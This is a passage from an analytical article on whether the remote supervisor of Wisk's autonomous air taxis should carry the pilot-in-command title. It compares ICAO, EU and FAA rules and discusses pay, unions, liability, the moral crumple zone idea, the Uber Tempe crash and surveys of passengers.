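ICAO has taken the opposite approach. Its standards call for a remote pilot-in-command, designated by the company and responsible for the safe conduct of the flight. ICAO's standards for remote pilot licenses have applied since November 2022. Its standards for the international operation of remotely piloted aircraft, and for their airworthiness, were due to apply from November 26, 2026.

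These standards are of limited help to Wisk. ICAO developed them for flights under instrument rules, such as cargo flights, and left out fully autonomous aircraft and flights carrying people. Its 2015 manual on remotely piloted aircraft also left out ground stations that manage more than one aircraft at a time. The standards cover only international flights, so they would matter for an air taxi from San Diego to Tijuana but not for one within California.

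The European Union's 2019 drone regulation does cover passenger flights. It sorts flights by risk into open, specific and certified categories. Any flight that transports people belongs in the certified category, where the authorities must certify the aircraft and the company. The remote pilot needs a license "where applicable", which could allow flights without a licensed remote pilot. The regulation sets out training for remote pilots in the open and specific categories but not in the certified category. The EU's detailed operating rules for air taxis, adopted in 2024, cover aircraft with a pilot aboard.

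| Rules | Who answers for the flight | Qualification | People aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107 | Remote pilot in command | Certificate, after a written test | No |
| Part 108, as proposed | Operations supervisor, for all flights | The company decides; five hours for flight coordinators | No |
| ICAO | Remote pilot-in-command | Remote pilot license | Not covered |
| EU certified category | Remote pilot | License "where applicable" | Yes |

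The EU also defines a remote pilot more broadly than Boeing and Wisk do. Under its basic aviation law, a remote pilot either flies the aircraft by hand or monitors its course while it flies automatically and can intervene to change that course at any time. Wisk's supervisor watches the flight and can order a new route, so would probably be a remote pilot in Europe, whatever Wisk calls the job.

A supervisor cannot change the course "at any time" if the command link fails. The 2019 regulation calls a flight autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene, so under that definition a Wisk flight could begin with a remote pilot and become autonomous partway through. European regulators would have to decide whether licensing the person on the ground is enough for such a flight, or whether the aircraft must also meet the standards for flying with no pilot.

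## Pilot or supervisor: the dispute over the title

European law would probably count Wisk's supervisor as a remote pilot, a title that Boeing and Wisk reject. They accepted a different title in 2022, when they wrote that each supervisor "will be the pilot-in-command (PIC) of its assigned aircraft". In the 2023 edition, they instead described the supervisor as "responsible for monitoring assigned aircraft", and they made the same change throughout the document.

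### What changed between the two editions

| Passage | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Row in the table of phases | "Pilot-in-command" | "Pilot" |
| List of the supervisor's duties | "the legal role of the PIC" | Coordination with air traffic control |
| Accepting a mission intent | "the legal equivalency of the PIC responsibility" | Responsibility for "operation and safety" |
| Watching several aircraft | Supervisors "function as PICs" | Supervisors "supervise" |
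| During the flight | "command authority" | "supervisory responsibility" |
| Glossary | Entry for PIC | No entry |

The companies also removed the term from the passages on takeoff, preflight duties and the ground crew. Counting the sentence quoted above, they removed it in at least nine places, so someone must have searched the text for it.

The supervisor's powers barely changed. In both editions, a supervisor who accepts a mission intent becomes the final authority over changes to it, takes on "legal responsibility" for the mission, and can override the aircraft while the command link works. The list of duties in the 2023 edition still includes "command authority". In the same edition, Boeing and Wisk dropped the title of pilot and promised for the first time to meet the existing "definition of a pilot".

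Two other edits seem to go beyond wording. In 2022, supervisors were to approve any change to the mission intent of an aircraft in flight, but the same passage in 2023 covers only changes before departure. This may be a mistake, because another passage still has the supervisor approving updates during the flight. The supervision ratio also changed. In 2022, Boeing and Wisk wanted operations centers that allowed at least three aircraft per supervisor. In 2023, three was the maximum, and a footnote allowed for ratios of 1:1 or 1:2, depending on studies of human performance and on regulators.

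### Possible reasons for the change

The companies have not publicly explained why they dropped the title. In its press release, Wisk attributes the revisions to feedback from industry and government and to the FAA's updated concept for urban air mobility. *Wisk Updates ConOps for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (Macey, 2023) gives the same two reasons. The plan's summary of changes does not mention the supervisor's title.

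The FAA's wording did not require the change. In its first concept for urban air mobility, from 2020, the agency foresaw that the pilot in command might move from the aircraft to a remote location, so it evidently did not object to a person on the ground holding that title.

The supervision ratio is a more plausible reason for the title "supervisor". According to the 2023 footnote, existing flight rules do not include one person supervising several aircraft. Calling that person the pilot in command of three aircraft at once invites a legal argument that "supervisor" postpones.

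The companies may also have wanted to leave the job's qualifications undecided. Wisk's article about the new role leaves open whether the supervisor must be a pilot, and a second copy on Wisk's website is dated November 1, 2023, about seven weeks before the new edition came out. Under current rules, a pilot in command of an air taxi needs a pilot certificate, so the 2022 wording implied that the supervisor must be a pilot. This explanation fits the dates best, but it is a guess.

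Wisk has not settled on one name since. It tells the public that the supervisor "acts as pilot-in-command". Gary Gysin, Wisk's former chief executive, calls the role "more akin to ATC than a traditional pilot" in an interview with the consulting firm Roland Berger, *Urban Air Mobility Targeting autonomous flight operations from the beginning*. Tyler Painter, Wisk's chief financial officer, told a House subcommittee that "remote crewmembers" would supervise the flights and talk to controllers (*Written Testimony of Tyler Painter*, 2025).

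Neither of the newer descriptions, controller and remote crewmember, fits the supervisor well. A controller also watches several aircraft on a screen, but a pilot may refuse a controller's instruction in an emergency, and on a Wisk flight the supervisor would have to make that refusal. Federal rules define a crewmember as someone assigned to duty "in an aircraft", which excludes anyone working remotely.

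### What hangs on the name

The supervisor's title has only a limited effect on whether the job requires a certificate. Congress has defined an "airman" to include a person in command who navigates an aircraft under way, as well as mechanics, dispatchers and tower controllers. Nobody may serve as an airman without a certificate for that job. Renaming the supervisor would not avoid this law if the supervisor still commands and navigates. Wisk could argue that its aircraft navigates itself, but that argument would be weak when a supervisor enters a new heading.

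The certificate does not have to be a pilot's. Airline dispatchers must pass written and practical tests, but they do not need a medical certificate. For domestic flights under Part 121, the dispatcher and the pilot in command share responsibility for preflight planning and for releasing the flight. If the company flew under Part 121 instead of the charter rules, the fleet manager would have to share the responsibility that the supervisor alone holds under the plan.

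Commercial pilots also need a second-class medical certificate, which they normally renew every year. Wisk refers to this barrier when it gives the example of a person in a wheelchair. The barrier exists in airline cockpits, but it does not exclude all disabled people from flying, because the FAA can let people with a stable disability fly once they show they can do so safely. Some pilots who cannot use their legs fly small aircraft with hand controls.

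Working hours would be harder to settle than either certificate. On unscheduled charter flights, a pilot flying alone may generally fly no more than eight hours in any 24. The rule does not cover one person supervising three aircraft at once. Three aircraft that each fly for 20 minutes and then spend 10 on the ground accumulate two hours of flight time every hour. If each aircraft's hours counted separately, the supervisor would reach the limit after four hours at the desk. If overlapping flights counted only once, the supervisor could work for about eight, and the company would need about half as many supervisors.

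The current fatigue limits might not apply to a pilot in command who works in an office, because they cover flight crew members, whom federal rules define as people in an aircraft. The limits could therefore exclude that pilot but cover one on board who has a single aircraft and less to do.

Lower pay is an obvious reason for a company to avoid the word "pilot", but the number of aircraft each person supervises affects costs far more. US commercial pilots, a category that excludes most airline pilots, earned a median of about $123,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table assumes that everybody works the same hours and that a supervisor without a pilot certificate would earn half as much.

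| Who is responsible | Yearly pay | Pay per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot aboard | $123,000 | $123,000 |
| Certificated pilot supervising three aircraft | $123,000 | $41,000 |
| Supervisor without a pilot certificate, three aircraft | $61,500 | $20,500 |

The company saves $82,000 per aircraft by moving a pilot to the ground and another $20,500 by hiring someone cheaper. It would therefore keep about four-fifths of the total saving if every supervisor were a licensed pilot.

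The title could also affect which union represents the supervisors. Under US labor law for airlines, workers vote on a union by "craft or class", and the National Mediation Board decides which workers belong to each one. A pilots' union could argue that supervisors belong with the pilots because they have final authority over flights, while a company could argue that they belong with the dispatchers. Pilots' contracts at large airlines also commonly reserve the airline's flying for pilots on its seniority list, so an airline that ran its own air taxis would have a reason to say that its supervisors do not fly.

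Liability depends more on what a person did than on their title. If a supervisor carelessly accepts a flight into a thunderstorm, injured passengers would normally sue the company, which is liable for its employees' negligence at work, and might also sue the manufacturer. The supervisor would mostly risk losing a certificate, paying a fine or, in an extreme case, being prosecuted. The title matters to the supervisor's own risk because the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, so the FAA can pursue that person without first working out who did what.

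### Wisk's argument for a new job

Wisk's best argument is that pilot qualifications cover the wrong skills. The supervisor never steers, so they would not use most of a pilot's training in handling an aircraft. They also need skills that few pilots practice, such as keeping track of three flights at once.

Wisk adds that airliners once carried navigators and flight engineers, until computers took over their work. It describes the supervisor as the next step and emphasizes that it does not propose to replace pilots on commercial airliners. The supervisor jobs would be new ones, in a kind of service that barely exists.

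The history is less reassuring than Wisk suggests, because navigators and flight engineers lost their jobs while the pilot in command remained. Wisk now proposes to automate the pilot's steering and leave the human only the command role. Its promise about airliners also cannot bind other companies. Wisk writes that its research will be the foundation for "all companies" that later fly autonomously at scale, and those companies may include airlines.

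Jon Lovegren, Wisk's head of autonomy, told Aviation Week that he expects supervisors to do very little on normal flights and does not want them to step in during emergencies. "We actually think that introduces more risk," he says, because people are bad at switching suddenly from relaxed watching to intense activity. The aircraft starts a landing by itself when something critical fails, so its safety does not depend on how quickly a person reacts. Lovegren also notes that pilot error contributes to a large majority of accidents.

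Accident statistics cannot settle that last point, because they omit the flights that pilots saved. Holbrook and colleagues at NASA tried to correct for this in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Of the 388 accidents in about 244 million airline flights worldwide over ten years, they attributed 80 percent, or about 310, to human error. An earlier study had found that pilots deal with a malfunction on about 20 percent of normal flights, which would be roughly 49 million flights. On these figures, pilots handled a malfunction about 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

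The comparison is also lopsided, because many of those malfunctions were minor and automation could have handled a large share of them. But it does show that removing the pilot removes successful responses as well as errors. Wisk would have to show that its aircraft copes with malfunctions at least as well as pilots do, and a low rate of pilot error on its flights would not be evidence of that.

### The pilots' unions

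The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) has argued for more than a decade that moving the pilot to the ground should not lower the standard for the job. In December 2014 its president, Lee Moak, told a House subcommittee that people who fly uncrewed aircraft should meet training and qualification standards equivalent to those for pilots of crewed aircraft. The argument applies even if the pilot does not fly by hand, because final authority requires judging weather, other traffic, and the aircraft's energy and condition at the same time. Pilots learn to do this by being in aircraft when conditions get worse.

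One example is the US Airways flight that landed on the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds disabled both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger had seconds to decide whether he could reach a runway. Controllers offered him one at LaGuardia and later one at Teterboro, but he judged that he could reach neither. All 155 people aboard survived. The NTSB later had pilots fly the emergency in a simulator. Several reached a runway when they turned back immediately, but the attempt failed when investigators added 35 seconds for recognizing the problem and deciding what to do.

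Wisk could reply that a computer does this calculation well. Its aircraft is designed to track continuously which landing sites it can reach, and it would detect that its motors had stopped in less than 35 seconds. The union's argument is stronger for situations that nobody programmed, such as needing to land on a river that is not on the list of landing sites. The union also has a point about routine decisions, because a supervisor who has never flown through a thunderstorm may be more willing to accept a forecast that looks merely poor.

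Internationally, the unions have concentrated on keeping two pilots in airliners, and in 2023 ALPA, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations formed a coalition to do so. Manufacturers had been exploring long flights on which one pilot would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In 2025, researchers commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that they could not show such flights to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls.

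The unions can fairly cite the study as a warning about removing people before there is enough evidence. But it covers cockpits designed for two pilots, and Wisk's aircraft has no cockpit. Lovegren himself stresses the difference. He told Aviation Week that nobody could take a piloted aircraft, "turn off the pilot controls" and call it autonomous, because the aircraft would need a different design and a new certification program.

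Both sides have money at stake. Pilots' unions gain members and bargaining power if supervisors must be pilots, and Wisk gains a larger and cheaper pool of applicants if they don't have to be. These interests are a reason to want a comparison of pilots and non-pilots, which Wisk has not published.

The protection a certificate gives someone who refuses a flight does not depend on such a comparison. Any FAA certificate, even one that required no flying, would give a supervisor part of that protection.

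### Regulators and the person who does not steer

Regulators have long separated command from handling the controls. On an airliner the captain is the pilot in command for the whole flight, even while the first officer flies the takeoff and landing. Under US logbook rules, a pilot with the right rating who is the only one handling the controls may record the time as pilot in command, although somebody else is legally in command.

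In both cases the person in command could also fly the aircraft, so these rules separate command from the act of steering but not from the ability to steer. The FAA went further with small drones. Its 2015 proposal for what became Part 107 called the responsible person an "operator". The final rule of 2016 changed the title to "remote pilot in command", partly because "operator" already had another meaning in aviation. It still required only a written test, so the title "pilot" did not guarantee flying skill.

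Shipping has faced a similar question. In 2022 a working group of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its degree of automation. The master might not need to be aboard, but should have "the means to intervene when necessary". The group later accepted in principle that one master might be responsible for several ships, and that masters might hand over to each other during a voyage if only one was responsible at a time.

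The group solved these problems, which are almost the same as Wisk's, without inventing a new title. A ship's master has more time to respond than a pilot, since a slow vessel with a fault can often stop or anchor. Still, the group's answer shows that "master" or "pilot in command" can describe a person ashore in charge of several vehicles, as long as the rules list what that person must be able to do.

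### Does the responsible person have to be able to intervene?

Responsibility for a flight can mean a duty to look after it before and during the flight, or answering afterwards for what went wrong. The working group's condition, that the responsible person must be able to intervene, is about right for blame over a particular event but too strong for the duty as a whole. Pilots stay in command even during failures they cannot correct. Similarly, a supervisor who loses the link to an aircraft can still have a duty to the flight, such as warning controllers, without deserving blame for where the aircraft lands.

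To intervene, the supervisor needs not only a button but also knowledge of the problem, an order that would help, and enough time to send it.

| Event | What the supervisor could do | Who could fairly answer for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast shows a storm before takeoff | Reject the flight | Supervisor, and the fleet manager who planned it |
| The destination closes in flight | Divert the aircraft | Supervisor |
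| A passenger falls ill | Divert, on the hospitality staff's report | Supervisor and hospitality staff, each for their own part |
| Another aircraft comes dangerously close | Override in theory, but hardly in time | Manufacturer, unless an earlier warning went unheeded |
| The link fails and the weather then worsens | Warn controllers | Company and manufacturer; supervisor only for accepting the flight |
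| The stability control fails | Nothing useful | Manufacturer, and the company if it neglected maintenance |

The table divides responsibility much more narrowly than Boeing and Wisk do when they make the supervisor responsible for "the operation and safety of the aircraft". Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already divides responsibility in a similar way for cars. The person in the driving seat of an authorized self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for other duties, such as insurance and taking over when the car issues a valid request. A government-authorized company is responsible for how the car drives.

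An air taxi rule could copy this division and call the supervisor the pilot in command for the decisions in the first three rows. The unions might object that final authority would no longer rest with one person. But the supervisor's authority is already incomplete on a flight without a pilot aboard. A broad title does not extend that authority, and the supervisor may be blamed for decisions outside it.

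### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person in a highly automated system can absorb moral and legal blame in the same way, which protects the technology but harms the nearest human. This can happen without anyone intending it.

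One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Early accounts stressed the mistakes of the operators, who were acting on their instrument readings.

A supervisor depends on displays in the same way. If a workstation showed that an aircraft had accepted a diversion when it had only received the order, the supervisor might turn to another flight. The record would later show that the supervisor failed to follow up. Investigators would need to find out what the screen had displayed, but whoever designed it would have an interest in the inquiry stopping at the supervisor's mistake.

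Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and did not recover. Elish objects to accounts that describe only the pilots' errors and leave out a design that left them with an unfamiliar problem after hours of automated flight.

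Wisk's design avoids that handover because the automation never passes the controls to anyone, which is an advantage over systems that keep a person in reserve. It does not remove the crumple zone, however, because the supervisor has still accepted legal responsibility for the flight. The supervisor would then be blamed for accepting the mission intent, which they may have reviewed in a few minutes.

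### The death in Tempe

The best-known prosecution of a person who monitored an automated vehicle followed a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road away from a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the automation made a mistake.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and so could not predict her path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When the software calculated that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held back hard braking for one second, a delay that Uber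 had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's maker, whenever Uber's own system was driving.

Vasquez had been looking down toward the center console for about a third of the trip, and she looked up about a second before the impact. Police found that her phone had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and was looking at work messages.

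In its 2019 report, the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak risk assessment and its failure to deal with drivers who grew complacent about the automation. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. It recorded its drivers on camera but rarely checked the footage.

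In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because the case never went to trial, no court ruled on how to divide responsibility between a person who monitors a machine and the company that built it.

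This case seems to fit the idea of a moral crumple zone only in part. Vasquez had a brake pedal and a clear instruction to watch the road, and the police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. Someone who neglects a duty they could have carried out is not simply taking the blame for a company. The case supports Elish's argument mainly because Uber, which had built the delay and removed the second person, was not charged.

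The closest comparison to Vasquez's case is a Wisk supervisor who is looking at a phone when the screen shows that the destination has closed, and who diverts the aircraft too late. The supervisor could not stand trial for failing to brake, but would have had the time and the means to act, as Vasquez did. Lovegren expects supervisors to be doing "very little", which makes such a lapse more likely, because having little to do was part of the problem in Tempe. If the company has built a job in which attention predictably fades, investigators should ask why it did so before they examine the supervisor's lapse.

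One difference favors Wisk. Uber relied on its driver to catch what the software missed, whereas Wisk says its aircraft does not need the supervisor in an emergency. If that is true, a supervisor's inattention should rarely be enough to kill anyone. Wisk's lawyers would also find it hard to argue after a crash that the supervisor should have saved the aircraft.

### What passengers believe they are buying

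Wisk describes its people differently to passengers, writing on its public page about autonomous flight that it pairs its technology with human oversight "to guarantee safety, comfort, and seamless operations". A passenger could reasonably conclude that somebody on the ground would rescue the flight if the computer failed, but Lovegren does not expect a supervisor to do this. The supervisor contributes to safety by rejecting bad plans and finding another place to land, but this falls well short of a guarantee.

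Surveys suggest that many people want a human who can take over. In a survey of about 8,000 people that the bank UBS published in 2017, 54 percent said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and 17 percent said they were likely to. Among respondents aged 18 to 34, about 30 percent were willing. In a Pew Research Center survey of 4,135 US adults the same year, 87 percent favored requiring driverless vehicles to have a person in the driver's seat who could take control in an emergency.

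Both surveys are old, and almost none of the respondents had used the vehicles they were asked about. The UBS question was about airliners, and a ten-minute air taxi flight may seem less daunting. Most participants in DLR's air taxi simulation were open to flying without a pilot aboard.

People also care where the pilots are. In 2015, Winter, Rice and colleagues asked participants in India and the United States about airline flights with both pilots in the cockpit, one on the ground, or both on the ground. Participants were least comfortable with both on the ground, even though every version had two qualified pilots. Calling Wisk's supervisor a pilot might therefore reassure passengers less than the company or the unions would expect.

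None of these surveys changed only the title, but a study of cars shows that a name alone can mislead. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on what they thought was safe to do with several driver-assistance systems, giving them only the systems' names. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or less for each of the other names.

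The same method would work for air taxis. Researchers could describe one flight to three groups, calling the person who watches it from the ground a "pilot in command" for one group, a "supervisor" for another and a "remote crewmember" for the third. They should then ask people whether they would fly and whether they believe this person could steer the aircraft. If "pilot in command" led more people to say yes to both questions, the title would be attracting passengers by implying that someone on the ground can steer, when nobody there can.
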